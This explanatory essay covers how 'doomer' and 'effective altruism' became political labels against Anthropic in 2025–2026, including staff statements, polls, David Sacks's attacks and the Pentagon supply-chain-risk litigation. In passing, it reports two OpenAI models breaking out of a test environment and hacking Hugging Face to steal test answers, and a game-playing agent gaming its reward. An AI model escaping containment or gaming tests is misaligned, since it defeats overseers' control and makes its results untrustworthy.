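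The signers came from far beyond Anthropic. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Google's head of AI safety and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quoted the company's view that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

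In *Pacing the Frontier*, the programmer akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list from the first day, which allows a rough comparison. The copy has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous.

| Employer | Signers on July 28, 2026 | Share of all signers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Slightly more than half of the signers worked somewhere other than Anthropic. But Google and Meta are many times larger, so Anthropic's employees were far more likely to sign than theirs. Anthropic had more than 2,000 employees in December 2025 and more than 5,000 in November 2026, so between a tenth and a quarter of its staff signed on the first day. They included a recruiter, an account executive and the head of Claude Code, its coding product, as well as safety researchers. Ben Mann, one of the calmer people Roose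 met, also signed.

The difference in belief is probably smaller than the difference in signatures. At Anthropic, the chief executive's name was near the top of the list, so signing carried little risk and may even have felt expected. An engineer at Google or Meta could have been just as worried without signing.

More than 1,300 people had signed the statement by September, but a person could sign it without being frightened of AI. It did not ask any company to slow down, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause." They wanted the option of one, which people can want without expecting a disaster. The statement also followed an incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. Some signers may have been reacting to that news rather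 than expressing a long-held philosophy.

Fear of AI was common among researchers well before 2026. Fortune cited a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When the question mentioned losing control of advanced AI, the figure rose to 10 percent. Taken literally, the two answers conflict, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster and can't be more likely than all of them combined. The figures are therefore rough guesses that depend on the wording. Even so, they suggest that Anthropic's worriers hold a stronger version of a view already common in their profession.

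In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of respondents were also at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. They were much more worried about people using AI to harm others, which was also Clark's main fear when Matthews met him in 2023. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

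A single poll can mislead, because "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer when a pollster asks about human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data. The wording did affect the results, and 37 percent chose a neutral middle answer when the polling organization Pew offered one. But more people were negative than positive in every survey, including Pew's, where the split was 52 percent to 9 percent. If "doomer" meant anyone with a gloomy view of AI, it would cover about half of Americans.

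Many voters share the staff's fear of AI but do less about it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) described a national poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument in May and June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Of every 27 voters who thought extinction likely, about 25 ranked at least two other issues higher. The employees who talked with Roose about catastrophe over lunch had chosen their jobs because of the same belief.

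## How did White House officials and technologists take up the labels?

The press covered effective altruism in Washington as a lobbying story before White House officials used the term as an insult. In October 2023, three months after Roose's feature, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created the year before. The first group of fellows cost about $2.9 million, according to *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, a grant record from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

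The critics in Politico's reporting were mostly academics who study the harms of existing AI. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, feared that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University professor who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, said the focus on cataclysm bordered on "fearmongering." Both thought that requiring licenses for advanced AI would protect leading companies, and Raji named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. Two years later, the Trump administration also made the accusation that fear of AI helps Anthropic keep out competitors, though it wanted less regulation altogether, whereas these critics wanted more regulation of the AI already in use.

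Open Philanthropy replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and give smaller ones an advantage. That June, Jack Clark had said he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners." Horizon denied choosing fellows for their beliefs, although according to a 2022 Open Philanthropy document, the program would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The article shows that a donor paid for staff who were likely to share its concerns, but not that the staff took instructions from the donor or from Anthropic.

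Politico also reported a tie that Matthews had missed, calling Jason Matheny, the RAND chief who had just joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, "a luminary in the effective altruist community." RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring.

Within days, the story reached Fortune, where Lazzaro (2023) wrote that an organization tied to OpenAI and Anthropic was "covertly wielding influence across Washington." "Covertly" was too strong, since Horizon listed its fellows on its website, but a former congressman told Politico that the fellows' backing should be fully disclosed. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* then combined the doomer and effective altruist labels. It said that many people avoid calling themselves effective altruists because of FTX, but that there are "many ways to tell" who subscribes to the ideology, which makes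 the label hard to shed by denying it.

### October 2025

The second Trump administration was suspicious of AI warnings. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* described a speech in which Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Vance also suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. In August 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote a long post on X about the "doomer" debate (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). Sacks believed that AI was improving gradually in a competitive market, and that predictions of doom and mass unemployment had been wrong.

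The confrontation with Anthropic began with a speech that Clark gave at a conference in Berkeley and published in his newsletter on October 13 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He recalled seeing frightening shapes in his dark bedroom as a child, then turning on the light and finding a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, he said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine." He explained in a preface that his fear was about complicated behavior that nobody can fully explain or predict, whatever causes it. He did not mean that AI systems must be conscious.

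Clark called himself an optimist about how far the technology would go and about people's ability to control it, but he also said he was "deeply afraid," for two reasons. First, he thought language models pursuing a vague goal such as being helpful had the same problem as an AI system he and Dario Amodei had written about in 2016. That system, playing a boat-racing video game, learned to steer in circles and repeatedly set its boat on fire to collect points instead of finishing the race. Second, AI systems had begun to write parts of the tools used to build their successors.

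Clark's policy requests were fairly mild. He wanted the public to force companies to publish data about jobs, mental health and misbehaving models, and he wanted AI experts to spend less time persuading people and more time listening to them. But a suspicious reader could use against him his statement that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things."

Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem." Bloomberg quoted the post in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to serve a company's interests. In Sacks's account, Anthropic frightens people, and states respond by passing laws that small companies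 can't afford to comply with.

The law most directly in dispute was California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to be more open about safety and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it before it passed. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. He would have preferred a federal standard, and said simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone. He compared transparency rules to food and medicine labels.

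Reporters who weighed the accusation mostly thought Clark was sincere. Zeff (2025), who was in the audience, wrote in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that the speech felt genuine and that a truly sophisticated strategy probably would not make an enemy of the federal government. Semafor's technology editor, Albergotti (2025), concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it." These are personal judgments, but Zeff's point about strategy doesn't depend on knowing Clark's motives. Still, angering the government doesn't rule out a strategy, because a company can expect to gain from state laws and misjudge how federal officials will react.

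Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, shared one of Sacks's posts and argued that the effective altruism and AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and was angry about losing influence. Krishnan, a former partner at the large technology investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in" laws for the whole country through California, and told safety groups to talk to "people in the real world" who use and sell AI.

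Sacks had described a company seeking an advantage, whereas Krishnan described a political movement. Krishnan's accusation is harder for Anthropic to answer, because the company can explain how a bill treats start-ups but can't speak for everyone who shares some of its worries.

Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said his firm, Greylock, had invested in it. He also praised Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and criticized unnamed labs whose bots "sometimes go full-fascist." *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sacks then called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump," and that Elon Musk, whose company xAI was not among the labs Hoffman praised, endorsed Sacks in one word. Hoffman replied that Sacks evidently had not read his post.

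By then the argument was as much about party loyalty as about AI. Hoffman had disclosed his investment, but it also made him an unreliable judge of Anthropic's motives. In a statement on October 21, Amodei corrected what he called inaccurate claims and agreed with Vance that AI should be used for things like medical breakthroughs. Sacks denied targeting the company. He pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, and he said Anthropic had cast itself as the administration's foe.

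### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025, Sacks extended the charge from one company to a network of donors. He wrote on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the public's distrust of AI with "propaganda money" from effective altruist billionaires, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. The phrase plays on "military-industrial complex," President Eisenhower's term for the alliance of armed forces and arms makers that he feared had too much influence. As evidence, Sacks cited work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, and a poll in which 83 percent of people in China but only 39 percent in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

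Weiss-Blatt had for years tracked how much effective altruist organizations spent on work on existential risk from AI. In *2023*, published in Techdirt, she wrote that they had put in half a billion dollars since 2014. Most of it came from Open Philanthropy, with smaller amounts from three other funds, including FTX's. She left out money for research on nearer problems such as jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. A later count came to $883 million.

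The billion-dollar figure depends on one more step. In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt explained that neither count included $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Adding it gives

$$500 + 665 = 1{,}165 \quad\text{or}\quad 883 + 665 = 1{,}548$$

million dollars, which she gave as roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. The institute therefore accounts for somewhere between 43 and 57 percent of the total. If it still holds some of that money, that part has not yet persuaded anyone.

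The amounts have since grown. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026, about the total Weiss-Blatt counted for a decade. She was right that a few rich donors pay for much of this work.

Her claim that the result was "top down" was weaker, because her map covers hundreds of organizations, including university labs, nonprofits and blogs. The effective altruist blogger Matthew Adelstein told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister." The network was also not very secret. Her totals come from public grant data, and a commenter on *Map of AI Safety v2*, a LessWrong post with the field's own map of its organizations, pointed out that AI Panic had used the map.

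Sacks's claim about public opinion requires evidence that the donors' money paid for messages, that the messages reached ordinary people, and that they made those people more hostile to AI. Weiss-Blatt's grant figures bear only on the first point, and they mix public campaigns with technical research that few people outside the field will read.

Until recently, most of the persuasion was aimed at elite institutions rather than the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging these institutions to take extinction seriously. Paying online video makers was a change of strategy. The Future of Life Institute started a fund for such projects in 2025 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Over a year, that is about 0.2% of the $665 million.

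These videos can reach many people. One paid collaboration got 1.6 million views for ControlAI, a British campaign group, compared with about 8,000 for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026. But views don't show that anyone changed their mind, and people's stated worries didn't match the campaign's message very well. Research by the Seismic Foundation, which works on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI, behind job losses and damage to relationships. Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter, as excerpted in Reletter's *AI PANIC*, described years of "human extinction" messages that had "failed to resonate with the public." If she is right, those messages don't explain the public's distrust well.

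The comparison with China is weak evidence because the two countries also differ in politics, news media and recent economic growth, any of which could affect opinions about technology. At Davos in January 2026, according to Fortune (2026), Sacks called the doomer mindset a "self-inflicted injury" and said optimism about AI was lower in Western countries generally. An explanation based on American donors would also have to account for the lower optimism in those other countries.

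Extinction became a popular subject in September 2026, after the Seismic finding. But according to Axios, the panic began when millions of people read the resignation post of Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic. The donors' long support for AI safety may have influenced what he and his colleagues believed. But the public was hearing from an employee about his own industry, which is hard to call manufactured distrust.

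### Cynics or fanatics?

The charge of "fear-mongering" in the service of regulatory capture implies that Anthropic cynically uses fear to make money. Krishnan's attack on the effective altruism lobby leans toward the opposite charge, that its members are ideologues who believe what they say. Sacks made both charges within a few minutes on March 27, 2026, in the All-In Podcast episode *Anthropic's Generational Run, OpenAI Panics, AI Moats, Meta Loses Major Lawsuits*. By then he had left his post as AI czar and was co-chair of the White House's council of science and technology advisers, as MRC Free Speech America, a conservative media watchdog, noted.

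Sacks praised Anthropic's products but said he objected to its wish for a "permissioning regime," under which companies would need Washington's approval to release models or sell chips abroad. He said the company's motives "may be pure," or it may be "ideologically motivated," but he still considered the proposal a form of regulatory capture because it would help big companies and keep new ones out. About eight minutes later, he called Anthropic "a political operation that's willing to get down and dirty."

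In October 2025, "regulatory capture" meant a deliberate strategy, but in March 2026 it meant an effect that even well-meaning people could produce. The newer accusation is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on knowing Amodei's intentions, but it no longer supports the claim that Anthropic's warnings are dishonest.

Another host, apparently David Friedberg, responded to a theory that Amodei opposed the Trump administration to attract left-leaning researchers. "I think he actually believes it," Friedberg said, adding that the company had also turned the belief into a branding exercise. He was talking about politics, but Anthropic could also be combining belief and marketing when it talks about the danger of AI.

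The cynical and fanatical versions conflict because a cynic will stop talking about catastrophe when the talk starts to cost money, while a fanatic will carry on and may accept large losses. People can ignore the warnings and look at who profits if the fear is fake, but if it is sincere, they have to ask whether it is justified, and they can't settle that by pointing out that Anthropic might benefit.

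Big Technology's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* suggested that doomers might have reached their conclusions in good faith but that people with other intentions were exploiting them. Economists call this pattern "bootleggers and Baptists," after the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons and the bootleggers who benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors.

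One person can also fill both roles. A chief executive may sincerely fear AI but never examine that fear closely because it suits the business. Or a true believer may decide that the danger justifies ruthless lobbying. Sacks's March remarks make the most sense as a description of idealists who use ruthless tactics. He can't consistently claim that the same people privately consider the danger unreal and that an ideology has convinced them it is real.

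People can also accuse someone of fear-mongering without thinking that AI is safe. *In which I make the mistake of fully covering an episode of the All-In Podcast*, a hostile LessWrong post about an earlier episode, credited the hosts with repeatedly agreeing that existential risk from AI was real. If the risk is real, a company that warns about it may still be self-serving, but the warning alone is not evidence of that.

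Critics with very different politics have also called the warnings self-serving. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accused the whole industry of this in a piece for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated systems. He wrote that cigarette companies had answered the threat of regulation by calling for more research, while AI companies "flood the zone" with possible future risks. He argues that fear helps companies avoid regulation, whereas Sacks argues that it helps one company obtain it. The same warnings might do either in different places, but anyone who says that fear serves the industry has to explain which effect it has on regulation.

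Sacks was back to the stronger language by August 2026. On another All-In episode, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense." Sacks called the alleged remark hubristic and again accused Amodei of regulatory capture, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

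Baker also blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI, and so held one executive responsible for much of what Sacks had earlier attributed to a billion dollars in donations. Amodei answered that the cause was "fundamentally a crisis of trust." He said the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet kept their promises to benefit the world. Sacks then described the dispute more as a disagreement about principle. He said Amodei thinks the most advanced AI is too powerful to distribute widely, while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize."

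### Disloyalty

By the summer of 2026, some writers were objecting to effective altruism's values as well as its money. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already invoked the movement to criticize Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of Claude. In July, Pirate Wires (2026), a technology and politics site, republished "Misanthropic Altruism," an essay from the magazine Compact. The essay begins with a parent's love for a daughter and accuses effective altruists of treating such preferences as an evolutionary defect. It concludes that the movement's utopia would mean "dissolving America in the name of humanity." It also describes Anthropic as a company "founded on EA principles."

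The essay is right that effective altruists try to count distant strangers' suffering as heavily as their neighbors', which is why many of them pay for malaria nets in distant countries. The rest of its argument goes much further. Even people who take the Giving What We Can pledge can spend nine tenths of their income on their families, and wanting to help foreigners doesn't commit anyone to abolishing their own country. The essay also treats the movement as a form of utilitarianism, which many of its members don't accept. Describing Anthropic as "founded by people influenced by effective altruism" would be accurate, though it makes the company sound less committed to a creed.

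The essay does not support Sacks's original accusation, though both writers attack the same people. Its charge of disloyalty depends on those people sincerely caring about humanity, because someone who only pretended to care in order to sell software would not dissolve America for humanity's sake.

The August essay in Pirate Wires (2026) is mainly about what AI employees will do with their fortunes. It estimates that the coming stock-market listings could free well over $100 billion for philanthropy, about ten times what Andrew Carnegie gave, and predicts that much of it will go through a few grantmakers close to effective altruism. This concern is reasonable whatever one thinks of the movement, because so much money would give those grantmakers great power. The essay's opening says that more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had urged the White House to slow their companies down,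 but the signers of that summer's statement also came from Google and Meta, and they asked for help developing the means to slow AI, not for a slowdown.

### The word "doomer" in the midterms

In the 2026 midterm campaign, industry-backed super PACs called AI safety advocates "doomers" and accused them of holding back American progress, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. Sacks had also started an AI super PAC. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers." The start-up newsletter TWiST Ticker summarized the same reporting under the headline *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, which used Sacks's phrase.

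None of this shows that the word appeared in campaign advertising. The Inquirer article describes how the super PACs talked about their opponents but quotes no advertisement that called a candidate a doomer. The word may not have worked on voters anyway. It is mostly used by people who already follow arguments about AI, and by September nearly three quarters of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so a candidate who used it as an insult would have risked offending many of them.

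## What happened when the Pentagon used "effective altruism" as an accusation?

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military had always forbidden the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons pick and attack targets without a human decision. In the fall of 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to drop them. Otherwise Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier threatens national security, or use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. The U.S. District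 Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats this account as undisputed.

The two sides had mostly been polite in private. At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," though he said other vendors had never raised them. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor. But Hegseth's January memo on military AI had included a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." Amodei publicly refused the ultimatum on February 26.

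### What the label did in Hegseth's post

President Trump responded first, more than an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company," said its "leftwing nut jobs" were putting American lives at risk, and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that Amodei and his company had cloaked themselves in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to "strong-arm" the military. He said the terms of service of Anthropic's "defective altruism" would never outweigh the lives of American troops. He then directed his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

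Neither post mentions surveillance or autonomous weapons. Someone who read only the posts would think Anthropic had defied the military out of arrogance, but wouldn't know what it had refused to do. The "effective altruism" label supplied a motive, and a sanctimonious ideology is easier to attack than a rule against spying on Americans. Hegseth, however, thought the main issue was who decides. If a private company should never limit what the military may lawfully do, it hardly matters which limits Anthropic chose.

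Hegseth also used the label in two ways that don't fit together well. "Cloaked" implies that the altruism is a disguise, and he then said that Anthropic's "true objective" was veto power over military operations. But he also accused the company of putting "Silicon Valley ideology" above American lives, which implies that its leaders believe what they say. David Sacks's earlier attacks had the same problem. Hegseth offered no evidence connecting effective altruism to the contract terms.

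Trump never mentioned effective altruism. He called Anthropic "woke," which usually refers to left-wing views about race, gender and social justice, subjects on which effective altruism has no particular position. Trump and Hegseth agreed on punishing Anthropic, but Trump accused it of "selfishness," while Hegseth accused it of a faulty kind of altruism.

### Do the two exceptions depend on altruist ideas?

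Amodei (2026) explained his refusal in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published the day before the posts. He did not mention altruism or human extinction. He used the word "existential" once, to describe the importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies.

Amodei's argument about surveillance explains why a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, and nobody has time to combine them all, but a powerful AI model could automatically build a full picture of the life of everyone in the country. Amodei thought this might be legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. "All lawful uses" would therefore have permitted the surveillance he objected to.

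His argument about weapons is more practical. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense," but that current AI systems were too unreliable to run them and that proper oversight did not yet exist. He had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable. This exception could disappear once the technology and oversight improved, so it is a poor example of a company imposing its ideology on the military.

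Effective altruists noticed this too. In *Department of War*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said they had never been prouder to belong to the movement. Another replied that Anthropic objected to "killbots" only because they weren't reliable yet. A third, who was not American, pointed out that Anthropic had not insisted on any limits to mass surveillance of foreigners.

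That last comment is the best evidence that the surveillance exception does not come from effective altruism. Amodei was making an argument about American civil liberties, and he said he supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A rule that protects only Americans from mass surveillance fits badly with the movement's concern for distant strangers.

Some evidence supports Hegseth's accusation. Amodei's January essay called for "bright red lines" against "AI-enabled totalitarianism," and a dictatorship that nobody could remove would be an existential risk in the broad sense that effective altruists use. The movement may have helped alert him to that danger. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the two limits would "undercut Anthropic's core identity," so the company's values mattered as well as Claude's technical limits.

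But people can hold those values without being effective altruists, and employees of rival labs had backed the same limits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists filings supporting Anthropic from the libertarian Cato Institute, the American Civil Liberties Union, former heads of the armed services and a group of Catholic theologians. They could think the government had treated Anthropic unlawfully without agreeing with the company about weapons. Still, they certainly aren't all effective altruists, and it would be hard to find any ideology they all share.

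### From a post to a designation

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so two courts later heard the dispute. The first law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems because of such a risk, which Congress defined as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Congress was worried about foreign attacks on American networks, and the department's 2012 instructions mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements." The second law, from 2018, covers the security of what the government buys. Anthropic is the first American company to receive the designation.

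Hegseth announced the designation on February 27. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, did not write the four-page memo justifying it until March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal decision the next day. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said "I think we are very close here." That same day, Anthropic received Hegseth's letter calling it a risk to national security.

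Hegseth's post also went much further than the law he used. The designation kept Claude out of certain military systems, but the post forbade contractors to do "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Under the post, a defense contractor could not have used Claude even to answer customers' questions on its website. At a March hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that this part of the post had no legal effect. When Judge Rita Lin asked why Hegseth had written it, the lawyer replied "I don't know," according to Law&Crime's *Pete Hegseth ran right into 'classic' violation of Constitution with 'Orwellian' directive*.

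It still affected Anthropic's business. Anthropic told the court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with doubts or fears about being associated with it, and that deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars had stalled. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

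### How Judge Lin used the words

Anthropic sued on March 9. Lin blocked the measures on March 26 in *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing people for protected speech. To win, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the punishment would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government did not contest the second point, and the posts mattered most for the third.

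Lin quoted "sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism,'" "corporate virtue-signaling" and "Silicon Valley ideology" from Hegseth's post, and "woke company" and "leftwing nut jobs" from Trump's. She used these phrases to interpret the word "strong-arm," which appears in both posts. She did not ask whether any of them were true, and Hegseth was free to dislike effective altruism and say so. "Strong-arm" could mean that Anthropic had bargained too hard over a contract, or that it had used publicity to pressure the government. Because the negotiations had been "cordial and amicable" and the posts repeatedly mentioned rhetoric and ideology, she concluded that the two men were probably complaining about publicity, which is speech.

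This inference is reasonable, but the posts alone don't settle it. "Sanctimonious rhetoric" refers to what Anthropic said, but "defective altruism," which Lin left out of her passage on motive, refers to its terms of service and so fits the government's claim that the dispute was about a contract. Lin had better evidence in Michael's memo, which complained that Anthropic had dealt with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press." She also had the timing. The two restrictions had been in place from the beginning, while the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and praised its work, and the threats came only after the dispute became public.

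In March, Lin had found that Anthropic would probably succeed. In her final ruling on August 27, she held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, and she again quoted the same phrases. She added that announcing the punishment on social media before the formal process had started made little sense except as a way to make an example of a critic. She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and that the designation was arbitrary.

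Lin ruled against Anthropic on its claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers and on some claims involving agencies that had done nothing or had taken only temporary steps. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them publicly, but she did not rule on its argument that the government had discriminated against its viewpoint, so she never decided whether they had punished it for its philosophy. Anthropic also could not use the ruling to get its military business back, because the department remained free to stop using Claude and choose another provider, as Lin (2026) had written in the March injunction.

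### The government's defense

The government argued that refusing a contract term is conduct rather than speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. This argument is serious because Amodei had warned about AI for years without anyone calling his company a threat to national security, and the government acted only when he turned down its terms. Michael's memo also listed several reasons for the designation, and its summary mentioned Anthropic's terms of service before mentioning the press.

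Michael's best point was about a meeting on December 4, 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. He called this a demand for an "approval role" in military decisions, while Lin saw it as an offer to relax the company's own rules. Both descriptions seem fair, and an officer in the middle of an operation would have good reason to dislike waiting for a software company's answer. But the department could have avoided the problem by buying from someone else.

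He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active military operation, and he worried that the company might disable or alter its model during a war. The government did not contest Amodei's assurance, given before the designation, that Anthropic had no objection to that use. It also did not contest Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. By the summer the government was arguing instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future version. Its lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the military can't inspect them like ordinary hardware, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

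That concern applies to every AI company, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, so the remaining question was whether it could trust Anthropic. If nobody can fully check a product, it is sensible to care about who makes it, and perhaps even about what they believe. But the department's stated reasons for distrusting Anthropic included the company's public criticism. If that were enough, any supplier of complicated technology could lose its government business for disagreeing in public.

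Michael called the March ruling "a disgrace." He said that Lin had rushed it out in 48 hours during a conflict, that it contained "dozens of factual errors," and that it interfered with the president's role as commander in chief. The ruling did come two days after the hearing. But in his sworn statements in the case, Michael had not answered Anthropic's main technical claims, and he had not disputed its account that the negotiations were friendly. His point about the president's authority was stronger and found more support in Washington.

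### A divided result

Anthropic challenged the second designation, under the 2018 law, in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April three judges declined to suspend the designation while the case went on. In their order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), they described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for Hegseth's decision. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested at the argument in May that the unpredictability of AI could justify the designation.

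On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought it was reasonable to designate a company that would not allow its products to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail. The majority also rejected the claim that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its views.

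The two courts were partly answering different questions. Lin had to consider Trump's ban across the whole government and Hegseth's order to contractors, which are hard to explain as precautions for military systems. The Washington court considered only whether the department could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, a matter on which judges usually defer to the military. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the Washington majority accepted that it was reacting to the refusal.

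Both cases were still open when last reported. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case, and the request was pending in mid-November. The appeals court in San Francisco had put the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction on hold until the Washington ruling, and that appeal was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the 2018 law.

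### "An effective altruist country"

The Pentagon apparently kept using the label after the contract dispute. In *P(doom)*, an opinion article in Imperial College London's student newspaper, Felix, Mathur (2026) reported that an X account linked to the department posted a picture on September 16 of Trump raising his fist in front of the Pentagon, with a caption saying that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country." Mathur did not name the account or explain its link to the department, so the post is much weaker evidence of official policy than Hegseth's statement under his own name.

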